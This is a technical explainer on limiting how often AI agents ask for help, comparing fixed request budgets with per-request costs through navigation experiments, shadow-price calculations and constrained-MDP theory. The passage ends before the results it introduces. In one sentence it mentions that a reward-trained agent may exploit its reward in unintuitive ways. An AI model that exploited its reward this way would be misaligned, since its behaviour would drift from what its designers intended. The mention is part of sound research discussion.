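# Fixed help budgets and per-request costs in training agents to ask for help

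## Why agents that can ask for help need a limit on asking

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Some agents can also ask for help during a task. Designers usually limit this ability, either by allowing a fixed number of requests or by subtracting points from the agent's score for each one.

*Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated household robot that could ask for help only twice. The robot had a single camera, no map and no way of telling where it was, and it had never seen the building before. It was told to "find a towel in the kitchen", so it passed by two towels in front of it because they were in a bathroom. Outside the bathroom it got lost and asked for help. It was told to turn 60 degrees right,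 go forward and turn left. This brought it nearer the kitchen, but it was still lost, so it used its second request. The new directions happened to bring a towel into view, and the robot walked to it unaided. If they had left it in the wrong corridor, it would have had to continue without help.

An episode is one attempt at one task, from the start until success, failure or the time limit. The helper is whoever answers the agent, and a request is any act of asking, whatever form the answer takes. In a real home, the helper would usually be the person who gave the order. In the towel episode, it was a program with the full map, which worked out the shortest route and put the next few moves into words. Newer systems often use another model as the helper. In *Ask to Evolve* (2026), for example, a separate model that takes in both images and text answers the navigating agent's questions.

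An agent's policy is the rule that picks its next action, and it is usually a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring the largest total reward. In imitation learning, a teacher supplies the right action for each situation and the policy learns to copy it. Nguyen and colleagues used imitation learning. The training method affects which limits on asking are possible, because a per-request cost has to be subtracted from a reward, while a cap on the number of requests works with either method.

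### What happens when help is free

If the helper's answers are always right and asking carries no penalty, an agent can perform as well as the helper by asking before every move and following the answers. Learning to act alone can't improve on that. In *HELP! Training assistive indoor agents to ask for assistance via imitation learning*, a blog post on the towel-finding project, Microsoft researchers write that without a budget, the agent will learn to ask at every step, which defeats the purpose of having an assistant. A weak limit may not prevent this. In *Just Ask*, Chi, Eric and colleagues (2019) penalized their navigation agent for each question, but it still asked at every step until they added a reward for staying close to the route in its instructions.

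Nguyen and colleagues treat raising the success rate and limiting requests as conflicting objectives, since more help can only raise the success rate in their task. In buildings that were new to it, their agent reached its goal in 6.4% of episodes when it never asked and in 34.5% when it had learned when to ask. In buildings it knew from training, the figures were 28.4% and 52.1%. Chi and colleagues' results show the effect of a larger penalty for each question. In new buildings, their agent with the smallest penalty asked 1.92 questions per episode and succeeded 73% of the time. An agent with five times that penalty asked 0.15 questions per episode and succeeded 49% of the time, barely better than the 47% of an agent that could not ask at all. These figures alone don't determine the right number of questions, so someone has to decide how much extra success justifies asking one.

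The argument for asking at every step assumes that the helper is always right and that asking carries no penalty. If the helper makes mistakes, constant asking may no longer be the best policy. Asking also usually carries some penalty, even when the designer sets none explicitly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Good Time to Ask*, trained agents to find objects in simulated kitchens, where each request used up a time step and each time step deducted 0.01 points. Finding the object earned 10 points, so such a small penalty does little to limit asking.

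Even if an agent succeeds by asking constantly, its helper has other things to do, and this matters more as people run several agents at once. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the example of two coding agents working for the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped until that person answers. If one of them could have found its answer in existing files, its question has needlessly delayed the other agent's task, which it may know nothing about.

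An agent trained with unlimited help may also come to depend on it. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent that could always ask whether the target object was in view and, if it was, received an outline of the object. The agent succeeded in 70.9% of episodes in familiar kitchens with familiar objects, but in only 4.8% when the researchers took the helper away. An agent that had never been able to ask succeeded in 35.2% of episodes in the same kitchens.

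I would be wrong to read this as direct evidence for a cap or a charge, however, because Zhang and colleagues' remedy was neither.

They removed the helper from some training episodes. When the helper was present in three quarters of episodes, the agent succeeded 72.1% of the time with help and 33.9% without it, recovering nearly all of its lost ability to act alone. A budget probably has some of the same effect, since an agent that has used up its requests must practise acting alone, but they did not test this.

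### A number of requests or a price

A help budget is the maximum number of requests the agent may make in one episode, and the helper refuses any beyond it. The remaining budget is the number of requests the agent has left. In the towel episode, it is two at the start and zero after the second set of directions. A request cost is an amount the designer subtracts from the agent's reward for each request, with no cap on the number of requests.

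Write R for the reward the agent earns from the task itself in an episode, N for the number of requests it makes, and E for the average over many episodes. The limits then look like this, with an average budget as a looser relative of the help budget:

| Limit | What training tries to maximise | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Help budget | E[R], with N ≤ B in every episode | B, a number of requests |
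| Average budget | E[R], with E[N] ≤ b | b, a mean number of requests |
| Request cost | E[R − cN] | c, the task reward that one request must be worth |

With a help budget, the designer doesn't have to say what a request is worth. Nguyen and colleagues chose a budget for this reason: once the user has fixed the number of requests, the only thing left to maximise is success. They add that the number still indirectly implies a trade-off between success and requests. A designer who allows two requests but refuses a third has implicitly put some value on the third.

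A request cost specifies how much each request counts against success. If success earns 10 points and each request subtracts 1, ten requests cancel out one success, and an agent should ask only if it expects to gain more than a point by doing so. However, the designer gives up control over the number of requests. Chi and colleagues' agent with the lowest request cost asked 1.25 questions per episode in familiar buildings and 1.92 in new ones, though the cost was the same in both. A budget may be easier to set for a designer who knows how many interruptions a household will tolerate, while one who can put a price on an employee's time may prefer a request cost.

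An average budget limits the mean number of requests over many episodes and lets single episodes exceed it. With a hundred episodes and a limit of three, a per-episode budget allows only three requests on a hard task that needs five, and the requests that easy tasks leave unused are lost. An average budget gives the agent about 300 requests for all hundred tasks, so it can make none on the easy ones and five on the hard one. The helper's maximum total workload is the same either way, but with an average budget much of it may arrive at once. An average budget also differs from an average that researchers report. Chi and colleagues give the mean number of questions per episode, but that mean resulted from the penalty they set for each question and was not a limit on the agent.

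### Help during a task and teaching before it

Much of the research on limited help is about a different kind of help, the advice, labels or demonstrations that an agent receives while it is learning. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) had a trained agent teach a beginner to play the arcade game Pac-Man by suggesting moves. The teacher could give at most 1,000 pieces of advice during training, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. For some students, the best teachers spread this advice over dozens of games. The teacher gave no advice while the researchers measured what the student had learned.

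A limit of that kind restricts what goes into the policy during training, while a help budget restricts the help that the finished policy can request as it works. The benefits also differ in how long they last. A good piece of advice during training can improve every later episode, but directions to the kitchen mostly help with the current search for a towel. Nguyen and colleagues separate the two roles by using a teacher, who supplies correct actions only during training, and an advisor (the helper), who answers requests both during training and afterwards.

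Some agents keep learning while they work. In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020), a robot chooses before each episode whether to act on its own or hand the controls to a person. The person's actions complete the task and also serve as training data, so asking for help now can reduce the need to ask later. A cost that covers only the current episode leaves out this later benefit.

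### What to count

The simplest way to limit help is to count requests, but this treats a one-word answer and a page of directions as equal. Nguyen and colleagues correct for this by also fixing the share of the episode that the agent spends under help. If each answer covers the next k steps, the episode lasts T steps and the agent may make B requests, that share is τ = B × k / T. They set τ to 0.4 and k to 4, so the agent gets two requests in a 20-step episode. If each answer covered eight steps, it would get only one. This allows a fairer comparison between helpers who give long answers and those who give short ones.

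Chi et al. and Zhang et al. both report requests as a percentage of all the agent's actions. This helps compare episodes of different lengths, but it can mislead, because an agent that wanders longer between requests will look more independent.

When a language model asks for help, the budget can be a limit on the length of the answer. In *Learning to Ask* (2026), a small language model consulted a larger one whose answers were limited in tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. The small model could put its questions in any form. Under tight limits, it mostly told the larger model to be brief. Under looser limits, it increasingly passed on the original task.

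Other researchers count the helper's time. Rigter and colleagues charge the agent one amount for a demonstration and another for a failure, because a person has to rescue the robot when it fails. I find this unit the most instructive, since it shows that an agent can waste its helper's time by asking too little. Wang and colleagues charge one amount for interrupting the person and another for the work of answering. An agent that finds the information before the person gets to its question can withdraw the question and be charged only for the interruption.

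Even a careful count of a teacher's answers can leave out the effort of watching the student. Torrey and Taylor's teacher watched every situation its student met, although it gave no advice in the great majority of them, and its budget did not count the watching. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, a 2016 follow-up, counts the teacher's attention as well as the messages, with a human teacher in mind.

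### Where the two limits came from

The idea that a learner might ask for advice when unsure is older than the budgets. Torrey and Taylor trace it to a 1996 thesis by Jeffery Clouse. In 2013, they fixed the amount of advice and let the teacher decide when to give it. They did this mainly to spare the student, since they hoped that such teachers would one day train people, whose patience is limited. They also mention limits on communication, and the risk that too much advice from a very different teacher could hinder learning. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) continued this work in Pac-Man in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021) studied the problem from the student's side in *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation*. By then, researchers were also limiting help during the task itself, not only during training. Nguyen and colleagues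 gave their navigation agent a fixed number of requests per episode in December 2018, and a year later Chi and colleagues penalized theirs for each question.

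## When it pays to ask under a budget and under a cost

At every step, an agent that can ask for help has to choose between asking and acting alone. A per-request cost subtracts a fixed amount of reward each time the agent asks. If the agent has a fixed help budget instead, each request leaves it one fewer chance to ask later, and it has to estimate the value of that chance.

### The rule under a cost

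Let s stand for the agent's situation: where it is, what it has seen and how much time is left. Let V(s) be the most reward it can expect from there to the end of the episode, after paying c for each request. If it acts alone, it earns r_alone on the next step and reaches a new situation, s_alone. If it asks, it earns r_ask, pays c and reaches s_ask. When the next situation is uncertain, V stands for an average over the possibilities. Asking is better when

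r_ask − c + V(s_ask) > r_alone + V(s_alone)

or, with the terms rearranged,

[r_ask + V(s_ask)] − [r_alone + V(s_alone)] > c

The left side is the value of the request, which is the expected gain from asking now instead of acting alone. The agent should ask whenever this value exceeds c. For example, if success earns 10 points, a request costs 1, and the answer has no other effect, the agent should ask when help would raise its chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. This threshold is the same at every step, and earlier requests matter only if their answers have changed the agent's situation.

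### The rule under a budget

A robot lost in a corridor will do better on average with two help requests left than with none, so the state has to include the remaining budget b. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) do this for a language model that may query a search engine a limited number of times, defining the state as the text so far and the number of searches left. Each search lowers that number by one, and at zero the model can only reason and answer. *All Language Models Large and Small* (2024) adds the same kind of counter to a system that can call on a larger model, and proves that the system then stays within its budget with probability one, rather than only on average.

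Let V(s, b) be the most task reward the agent can expect from situation s with b requests left. It is the larger of two totals:

- acting alone: r_alone + V(s_alone, b)
- asking: r_ask + V(s_ask, b − 1)

With no requests left, only the first is available. V is zero at the end of the episode, so anyone who knows the probabilities can calculate it backwards from there.

Suppose for now that the answer changes only the reward of the next step, and that the agent reaches the same situation s′ whether it asks or not. It should then ask when

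r_ask − r_alone > V(s′, b) − V(s′, b − 1)

The left side is again the value of the request. The right side is the shadow price, which is the future reward the agent loses by having one request fewer. Economists use the term for the improvement that one more unit of a scarce resource would make possible. The shadow price comes entirely from what the agent could do with the request later, not from a fee charged to the agent.

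Arlotto and Gurvich (2017), in *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem*, derive the same rule for an employer who interviews candidates one at a time and may hire only a fixed number of them. A candidate's ability corresponds to the gain from help, and the number of open posts to the remaining budget. They prove that the employer's hiring threshold depends only on how many candidates and open posts remain, not on the quality of the people already hired. Likewise, an agent that gained a lot from its first request has no reason to be more or less willing to make a second.

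The shadow price can't be negative, because the agent is free to leave a request unused. It is zero at the last opportunity, when there is nothing left to save for, and earlier if the agent has a request for every remaining opportunity. Where opportunities are similar, it falls as time passes, because the agent has fewer chances to find a better use for the request. It rises when the agent uses a request, because the remaining ones become scarcer. Nguyen and colleagues remarked that a cap implies a trade-off between success and requests. The shadow price is that trade-off, and it has no single value for the whole episode, whereas a request cost stays fixed.

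### Five junctions and one request

Suppose an agent passes five junctions in a building and may ask for help only once. At each junction, help would add between 0 and 1 reward points, with all values equally likely and each gain independent of the others. The agent sees the gain at the current junction before it decides whether to ask, but not the gains at later junctions.

At the fifth and last junction, the agent has no reason to keep its request, so the bar is 0 and its expected gain is 0.5. Keeping the request at the fourth junction is therefore worth 0.5, and the agent should ask there only if it would gain more than that. This happens half the time, with an average gain of 0.75. Otherwise, the agent moves on and gains 0.5 on average at the fifth junction. An unused request is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625 on arrival at the fourth junction, which is the bar at the third.

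The same calculation works at any junction. If keeping the request is worth w, the agent asks with probability 1 − w and gains (1 + w)/2 on average when it does. With probability w it keeps the request, which is still worth w. An unused request is therefore worth (1 + w²)/2 when the agent arrives at that junction, and this value is the bar at the previous junction. Repeating the calculation gives the bars for one request, and a similar calculation gives those for two and three.

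| Junction | Bar with one request left | Chance of asking here, with a budget of one | Bar with two left | Bar with three left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.742 | 26% | 0.579 | 0.421 |
| 2 | 0.695 | 23% | 0.5 | 0.305 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 19% | 0.375 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 16% | 0 | 0 |

An agent with one request gains 0.775 on average if it uses the falling threshold, compared with 0.5 if it always asks at the first junction. If it could see all five gains in advance, it would pick the largest, which averages 0.833. The falling threshold therefore achieves more than four fifths of the improvement possible with perfect foresight.

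Arlotto and Gurvich trace this problem to Cayley in 1875 and Moser in 1956. *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (2026) treats Moser's version with the same evenly spread values, but as losses to minimize. The first bar depends on the length of the episode as well as the number of requests. With one request, it rises from 0.742 to 0.850 when the episode has ten junctions instead of five.

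With two requests, the bar can rise or fall from one junction to the next, depending on whether the agent asks. Suppose help would gain the agent 0.6 at each of the first two junctions. It asks at the first, where the bar is 0.579. With one request left, it faces a bar of 0.695 at the second and doesn't ask. If the gain at the first junction had been only 0.3, the agent would have kept both requests and asked at the second, where the same gain of 0.6 would have exceeded a bar of 0.5.

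Each additional request adds less to the expected gain than the one before. The first adds 0.775, the second 0.634, the third 0.500, the fourth 0.366 and the fifth 0.225. The total is 2.5, the gain from asking at every junction.

### The same junctions at a fixed cost

With no cap and a cost of 0.8 per request, the agent asks whenever the gain exceeds 0.8. This happens at a fifth of junctions, so it makes one request per episode on average. Each request gains it 0.9 on average, so its average gain per episode is 0.9 before the cost and 0.1 after it.

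The gross gain of 0.9 is higher than both the 0.775 of the agent with a budget of one and the 0.833 of an agent with perfect foresight and one request. This is possible because the agent with a per-request cost asks more often in episodes with several good opportunities and not at all in episodes without any. It doesn't ask in 33% of episodes, asks once in 41%, and asks twice or more in 26%. If the helper can answer only one question per episode, the agent can't achieve a gain of 0.9.

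Capping this policy at one request afterwards doesn't make it good for a budget of one. If the helper refuses every request after the first, an agent with a bar of 0.8 gains 0.605, because it finishes a third of episodes without asking. The best constant bar for a budget of one is about 0.585, which gains 0.738, still less than the falling bar.

The difference is small in this example, but it grows with the number of opportunities. Arlotto and Gurvich compare each hiring rule with an employer who sees all the candidates before choosing. If the rule responds to the remaining posts and candidates, the expected shortfall stays below a fixed amount, however many candidates there are. For rules fixed in advance, including those that change over time on a preset schedule, the shortfall generally grows with the square root of the number of candidates, so four times as many candidates mean roughly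 twice the shortfall. These rules tend to accept candidates too readily and fill the posts too soon.

The proof assumes that abilities come from a finite list of values, and the square-root result applies to budgets in the middle of the range. If there are clearly fewer posts than candidates of the highest ability, an employer who waits for those candidates does almost as well as one with foresight. A constant bar may therefore be adequate for an agent whose budget is tiny compared with its number of excellent opportunities. For mid-range budgets, the responsive rule can be quite simple. Arlotto and Gurvich's rule depends only on the ratio of remaining posts to remaining candidates.

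### A fixed cost as an average budget

The 0.8 agent kept to one request on average but not in every episode, because request costs in general control only the average. The mathematics comes from constrained Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a second quantity and limits its expected total. If that quantity is the number of requests, the constrained problem is the average budget, which is to maximise E[R] subject to E[N] ≤ b, where b is now the permitted average and not the remaining budget. Altman's 1999 book is the classic treatment, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, explains several results from the theory.

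A common way to solve such a problem, which *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) sets out, is to replace the limit with a penalty for exceeding it. The result is called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[N] − b)

Here π is the policy and λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. The method looks for the policy that maximises L and the multiplier that minimises this maximum. For a fixed λ, the term λb is the same for every policy, so the best policy maximises E[R − λN], which is the objective under a request cost of c = λ. A designer who sets a request cost has therefore chosen a multiplier by hand. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) points out this link for its own system, in which a cheaper language model carries out a task and a separate controller decides when to consult a stronger one.

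Suppose a policy maximises E[R − cN] and makes n requests per episode on average. Another policy that makes n or fewer on average has no higher an expected total cost. If it also had a higher expected task reward, it would have a higher E[R − cN], contradicting the first policy's optimality. Every policy that is optimal for a fixed cost per request is therefore also optimal under an average budget of n requests per episode, where n is its own average. A similar argument shows that raising the cost never increases the average number of requests an optimal policy makes.

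In the junction example, the cost of 0.8 is also the shadow price of the average budget. If the permitted average rose from 1 to 1.1, the best gross gain would rise from 0.9 to about 0.98, or 0.8 points per extra request. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) uses the term in this sense and attaches one fixed shadow price to each of several budgets. The price can stay fixed because an average budget works like a very large pool of requests. After asking at the first of 500 junctions, an agent that started with 100 requests still has 99 for the rest, so its threshold for asking hardly changes, whereas an agent with one request for five junctions would have none left for the other four.

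This also means that the best behaviour in one episode depends on episodes the agent may never see. The blog post gives a small example with two scores, in which only the first step counts and the second score must not be negative on average. An agent that starts on the left can stay there and score nothing, or move right, which adds one point to the first score and takes one off the second. Starting on the right adds one point to both. If every episode starts on the left, the agent must never move. If three quarters do, it may move in up to a third of those cases. If only half do, it may always move.

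Under an average budget, how often the agent may ask on a hard task depends on how many easy tasks come with it. If a designer sets a per-request cost to reach a certain average number of requests, the right cost depends on the mix of tasks, and the average changes if the mix does.

An average limit can even interfere with the backward calculation behind V(s, b), which relies on Bellman's principle of optimality. Under this principle, the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the plan has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that when limits apply to expected frequencies, the only optimal policy may violate the principle. Limits that apply to each run don't cause this problem. A help budget is such a limit, so the principle holds when the state includes the number of requests left.

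In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) describe how a single policy trained for several budgets can exceed the tight ones and make up for it on the generous ones if the designer pools the limit over all training episodes. For instance, if half the episodes allow one request and half allow nine, a policy that always makes five meets the pooled average exactly and breaks every tight budget. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues avoid this by giving each budget its own limit on how often the policy may overspend, and they include the remaining budget in the state.

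Sowietzki and colleagues use both a fixed penalty per consultation and a cap of four consultations per task. Their controller's state includes whether it has consulted before but not how many consultations remain. The controller can therefore use a different threshold for the first consultation than for later ones, but it uses the same threshold for the second and the last if the rest of the state is the same.

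### Budgets that no cost matches

Every optimal policy for a cost matches some average budget, but the reverse isn't true: for some budgets there is no cost that produces the right policy. Suppose an agent has to find one room in a large building. Alone, it succeeds with probability 0.2. One answer brings it to the right floor and raises the probability to 0.3. A second answer brings it to the right corridor and raises it to 0.8. If success is worth one point, the totals after costs are:

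| Requests | Chance of success | After a cost of c per request | At c = 0.2 | At c = 0.3 | At c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 − c | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 2c | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

Asking once is better than not asking only if the per-request cost c is below 0.1, and better than asking twice only if c is above 0.5, so no cost makes the agent ask exactly once. The best policy asks twice when c is below 0.3 and doesn't ask at all when c is above 0.3. With a help budget of one, the agent asks once and succeeds 30% of the time.

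The gap appears because the second request is worth more than the first, 0.5 against 0.1, whereas in the junction example each request was worth less than the one before. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general condition that if the values of successive requests never increase, a graph of total gain against budget never bends upwards. In that case, each budget has a fixed cost per request that selects it. The condition assumes a fixed set of opportunities to ask, but real requests change which opportunities come later. Gaps of this kind could explain some failures to tune a cost. For example, *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found no penalty that produced a policy with two expert calls in one of its simulated worlds, though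 it attributes this to a high penalty distorting the reward and hindering learning.

Under an average budget of one request per episode, the agent can do better than 0.3 by tossing a coin before each episode, asking twice on heads and not at all on tails. It then makes one request on average and succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. But it exceeds a cap of one request in half the episodes, so this policy doesn't work for a household that will tolerate only one interruption per task.

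Average limits often require randomness of this kind. For an agent that runs indefinitely under limits on K long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that it needs to randomize in at most K states, so one average budget requires at most one such state. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, gives a linear program that calculates the best mixture of deterministic policies. Under a fixed help budget, an agent whose state includes the remaining budget can act optimally without randomizing, as Arlotto and Gurvich note for the employer in their model.

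Even the correct cost doesn't determine how the agent should mix asking twice with never asking. At c = 0.3, both policies and every mixture of them total 0.2 after costs, so an agent trained at that cost has no reason to prefer the mixture that averages one request. The blog post makes this point about optimal multipliers in general: the best constrained policy maximises the reward after costs, but so do many others, and some of them break the limit or leave part of the allowance unused.

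A designer might adjust the cost during training, raising it when the agent asks more than once on average and lowering it when the agent asks less. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* recommends updating the policy quickly and the multiplier, which here is the cost of asking, slowly. According to the blog post, this can't work when the best policy has to randomize, because the policy keeps swinging from one extreme to the other. In the post's one-state, two-action simulation, the policy settled at the right mixture only when the multiplier was updated faster than the policy. With a slowly updated cost, the agent in the large building would alternate between periods of asking twice in every episode and periods of not asking at all.

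### Help with lasting effects

In the junction example, an answer is useful at one junction and then has no further effect. Real directions change where the agent goes next, and a good answer may help for the rest of the episode. The rule under a budget then needs its longer form. Asking is better when

[r_ask + V(s_ask, b)] − [r_alone + V(s_alone, b)] > V(s_ask, b) − V(s_ask, b − 1)

The left side is what the request would be worth, including all its later effects, if it didn't reduce the budget. The right side is the shadow price in the situation the answer leads to. An answer that makes later help unnecessary therefore raises the left side and lowers the right.

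Leaving out an answer's later effects can reverse the decision. Suppose the first of the five junctions is at the entrance, and only the answer there includes a floor plan. That answer is worth 0.5 immediately and another 0.1 at each of the four later junctions, for a total of 0.9. An agent that counts only the 0.5 won't ask, because 0.5 is below the bar of 0.742, even though the full value is above it. The agent would make the same mistake under a cost of 0.8 per request.

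*Proactive Service Agents* defines the value of asking to include both the immediate effect of the exchange and how the answer changes later decisions. The second part is hard to measure. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) starts with a model that estimates the probability of success in the current state, but notes that this estimate doesn't capture how a request changes later states. Its method combines the estimates with a table of transitions between states to find a policy for a given budget.

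Many reinforcement learning systems discount later rewards, counting a point less the later it arrives. Sowietzki and colleagues chose not to, because their controller loses points for a consultation immediately but gains points for the resulting success only at the end. Discounting would make early consultations look worse than they are and push the policy towards asking late.

### Gains the agent cannot estimate

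The example also assumes that the agent sees the exact gain before it asks. If it sees nothing, every junction has the same expected gain of 0.5. An agent with one request then gains 0.5 on average wherever it asks, so it has no reason to save the request. At a cost of 0.8 per request, an agent never asks, since 0.5 is less than 0.8. At a cost of 0.4, it asks at all five junctions. No cost between these produces one well-placed request, because the agent can't tell the junctions apart.

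Partial information has a similar effect. Suppose the gain the agent sees is right half the time and otherwise an unrelated number from the same range. An agent that knows this should expect a gain of 0.5x + 0.25 when it sees x, so its estimates range only from 0.25 to 0.75. With a budget of one request, it can still gain 0.638 on average, because it only has to find the best of its five opportunities. With a cost of 0.8 per request, it never asks, although the helper's answers are as useful as before and the same cost led to one request per episode when the agent had perfect information.

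If the agent doesn't know that its information is poor, it asks whenever it estimates a gain above 0.8. It expects these requests to gain 0.9 points on average, but they actually gain 0.7, so each one loses 0.1 points on average after the cost.

On the other hand, an agent under a budget has to forecast how many opportunities are still to come and what they will be worth, whereas an agent under a cost can consider each junction separately, as long as answers have no lasting effects. Suppose an agent with one request follows the bars for five junctions, but the episode ends after the third. It leaves its request unused in 32% of episodes and gains 0.574 on average, whereas the right bars for three junctions would have brought 0.695. The agent with a cost of 0.8 doesn't have to change its rule when the episode is shorter.

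Designers often use the agent's uncertainty as a proxy for the value of a request. Sowietzki and colleagues argue that uncertainty alone isn't enough, because an agent may recover without help when it is unsure or need advice even when it is confident. Their controller uses how far the task has progressed, whether the latest output contains an error and whether the model has already had advice, but not the model's stated confidence. It learns from finished tasks what a consultation was worth in each of the 24 combinations of these conditions.

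The rule in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* is more cautious. It uses the low end of the likely range for a request's value. Even when a request has almost no cost, the agent asks only if that low estimate is above zero. A separate check can stop the agent from acting on a bad answer, but the agent still incurs the cost of the request.

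## Training an agent with a fixed number of requests

A robot in an unfamiliar building can't calculate when to ask for help, because it doesn't know in advance how valuable each answer will be, so its designers have to train it. Nguyen and colleagues trained their towel-finding robot to do this, and they describe the training in enough detail to follow it step by step.

They chose a hard limit because they assumed that more help always raises the success rate. This assumption suits their helper, who always knows the shortest route, but may not suit others. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the success rate of language-model agents on retail and airline tasks peaked at a moderate limit on clarifying questions. At higher limits it levelled off or fell, probably because redundant exchanges cluttered the agent's context. Such an agent may do better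 with a limit even if its helper has unlimited time.

### How many requests the robot gets

The robot moves through a simulator built from photographs of 90 real buildings. Its tasks have the form "Find a cup in one of the bathrooms", and it succeeds if it stops within two metres of a suitable object. It can turn left or right, look up or down, go forward, or stop.

Rearranged, the earlier formula for the share of steps under help (τ) gives the help budget B for an episode of T steps in which each answer covers k steps:

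B = T × τ / k

With T = 25, τ = 0.4 and k = 4, B is 2.5. The robot can't make half a request, so the program rounds B at random and allows two or three requests with equal probability. The fractional part of B is the probability of rounding up. A 12-step episode has a B of 1.2, so it allows one request 80% of the time and two 20% of the time.

Random rounding keeps the average share of steps with help at exactly 40%, however long the answers are. If the program always rounded down, a robot in a 25-step episode would have help for 32% of its steps with four-step answers and 40% with five-step answers, so a comparison between the two helpers would be unfair.

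In training, T is the average number of moves on the shortest routes to the goal. At test time, the route's length is meant to be hidden from the robot, so the program estimates T from training routes between the same two types of room, capped at 25. The estimate is only slightly above the average for those routes, so a task with a much longer route may be impossible in the time allowed, however good the help is. Every task needs between 5 and 25 moves, so no episode allows more than three requests.

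### One step of an episode

At each step, the robot decides whether to ask and then moves:

1. The navigation network takes in the camera image and the written goal, and gives each of the six moves a tentative probability.
2. A smaller request network chooses between asking and not asking. Its inputs are the image, the tentative probabilities, the internal state of the navigation network and the remaining budget.
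3. If the robot asks and has a request left, the helper works out the next four moves on the shortest route and puts them into words, such as "turn 60 degrees left, go forward 2 steps". The program puts these directions in front of the original goal and lowers the remaining budget by one. If the robot has no requests left, it gets no answer and its goal stays the same.
4. The navigation network runs again with the current goal and the outcome of the request decision, and the robot makes its move.

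The tentative probabilities give the request network a measure of the navigation network's uncertainty before the robot moves. The robot asks and moves in the same step, so asking takes no extra time and a refused request is harmless. If each request took up a step instead, an agent that kept asking after its budget ran out would waste the rest of the episode.

### The teacher's five rules

The request network learns by imitating a teacher, a program that knows the map, the robot's position and its tentative probabilities. The teacher decides that the robot should ask if any of these is true:

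- **Off the route:** the robot is more than 8 metres from the shortest path.
- **Confused:** the tentative probabilities are spread too evenly over the six moves.
- **Stuck:** the robot has stayed in the same place for the last nine steps.
- **Requests to spare:** the remaining budget is at least as large as the number of steps left.
- **About to leave the goal:** the robot is at the goal, but its most probable move is to go forward.

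Under the confusion rule, the teacher asks for help when the entropy of the robot's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, is within 1.0 of the entropy of a completely even spread. This is a broad definition of confusion. With natural logarithms, a robot that gives one move a probability of 80% and divides the rest equally among the other five still counts as confused.

Only the rule about spare requests uses the remaining budget. It covers a case where the shadow price is zero, but it applies very late. Each answer covers four steps, so a robot with two requests left could get directions for all of its last eight steps, but the rule doesn't make it ask until the last two steps.

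The other four rules do not depend on how many requests remain. A robot with one request left asks at the same level of confusion as a robot with three, although the best policy would usually be more selective with its last request. The request network receives the remaining budget as an input, but its teacher provides little training signal for using that input. The robot stays within its budget because of the refusal in step 3.

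### What happens during training

At each training step, the program adjusts the request network to make the teacher's decision more probable. The teacher's decision also determines whether the robot receives help until training ends, after which the request network determines when the robot asks.

To train the navigation network, Nguyen and colleagues have a navigation teacher make the correct moves for the robot during the four steps after a request. At other times, the robot picks its own moves and learns from the moves the teacher would have made. The teacher takes over after a request because directions stop being useful once the robot strays from them. If the helper says to turn left and the robot turns right, the remaining directions no longer lead to the goal. If the robot then learned to follow the teacher's new route, it might also learn to ignore directions.

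A disadvantage is that the robot never experiences its own mistakes in following directions during training, but it can make them afterwards. To test whether following written directions was a weakness, Nguyen and colleagues trained another robot whose helper gave the same directions but also took over the controls while they applied. This robot succeeded in 34.6% of episodes in new buildings, compared with 34.5% for the robot that had to follow the directions itself. Misread directions therefore seem to lower the success rate very little in this task, where the directions use only a few simple phrases.

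### Why they used a teacher instead of a reward

Nguyen and colleagues wrote the five rules by hand because the optimal teacher they would have preferred required too much computation. The best moment to ask depends on the robot's internal state and on how well it can currently navigate, which changes throughout training.

They give several reasons for imitating this teacher instead of rewarding success. They cite theoretical work showing that an agent can learn from fewer examples if it imitates a teacher with full information, and experiments in which imitation produced safer and more robust policies. They also warn that an agent trained on a reward may exploit it in unintuitive ways. Finally, a designer can put human knowledge into a teacher's rules, even if the rules depend on facts the robot won't have later.

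These reasons are plausible, but Nguyen and colleagues did not train a reward-maximising robot for comparison. Imitation also has a drawback under a budget, because a robot that copies its teacher perfectly won't save requests for better opportunities unless the teacher does. *Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019) kept imitation learning for a similar task with simulated human assistants, but also trained the agent to predict its own chances of making progress. That prediction is closer to the value of a request than confusion is.

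### How well the robot learned

Nguyen and colleagues compared the learned request policy with a robot that never asked and with a robot whose teacher decided when to ask even at test time:

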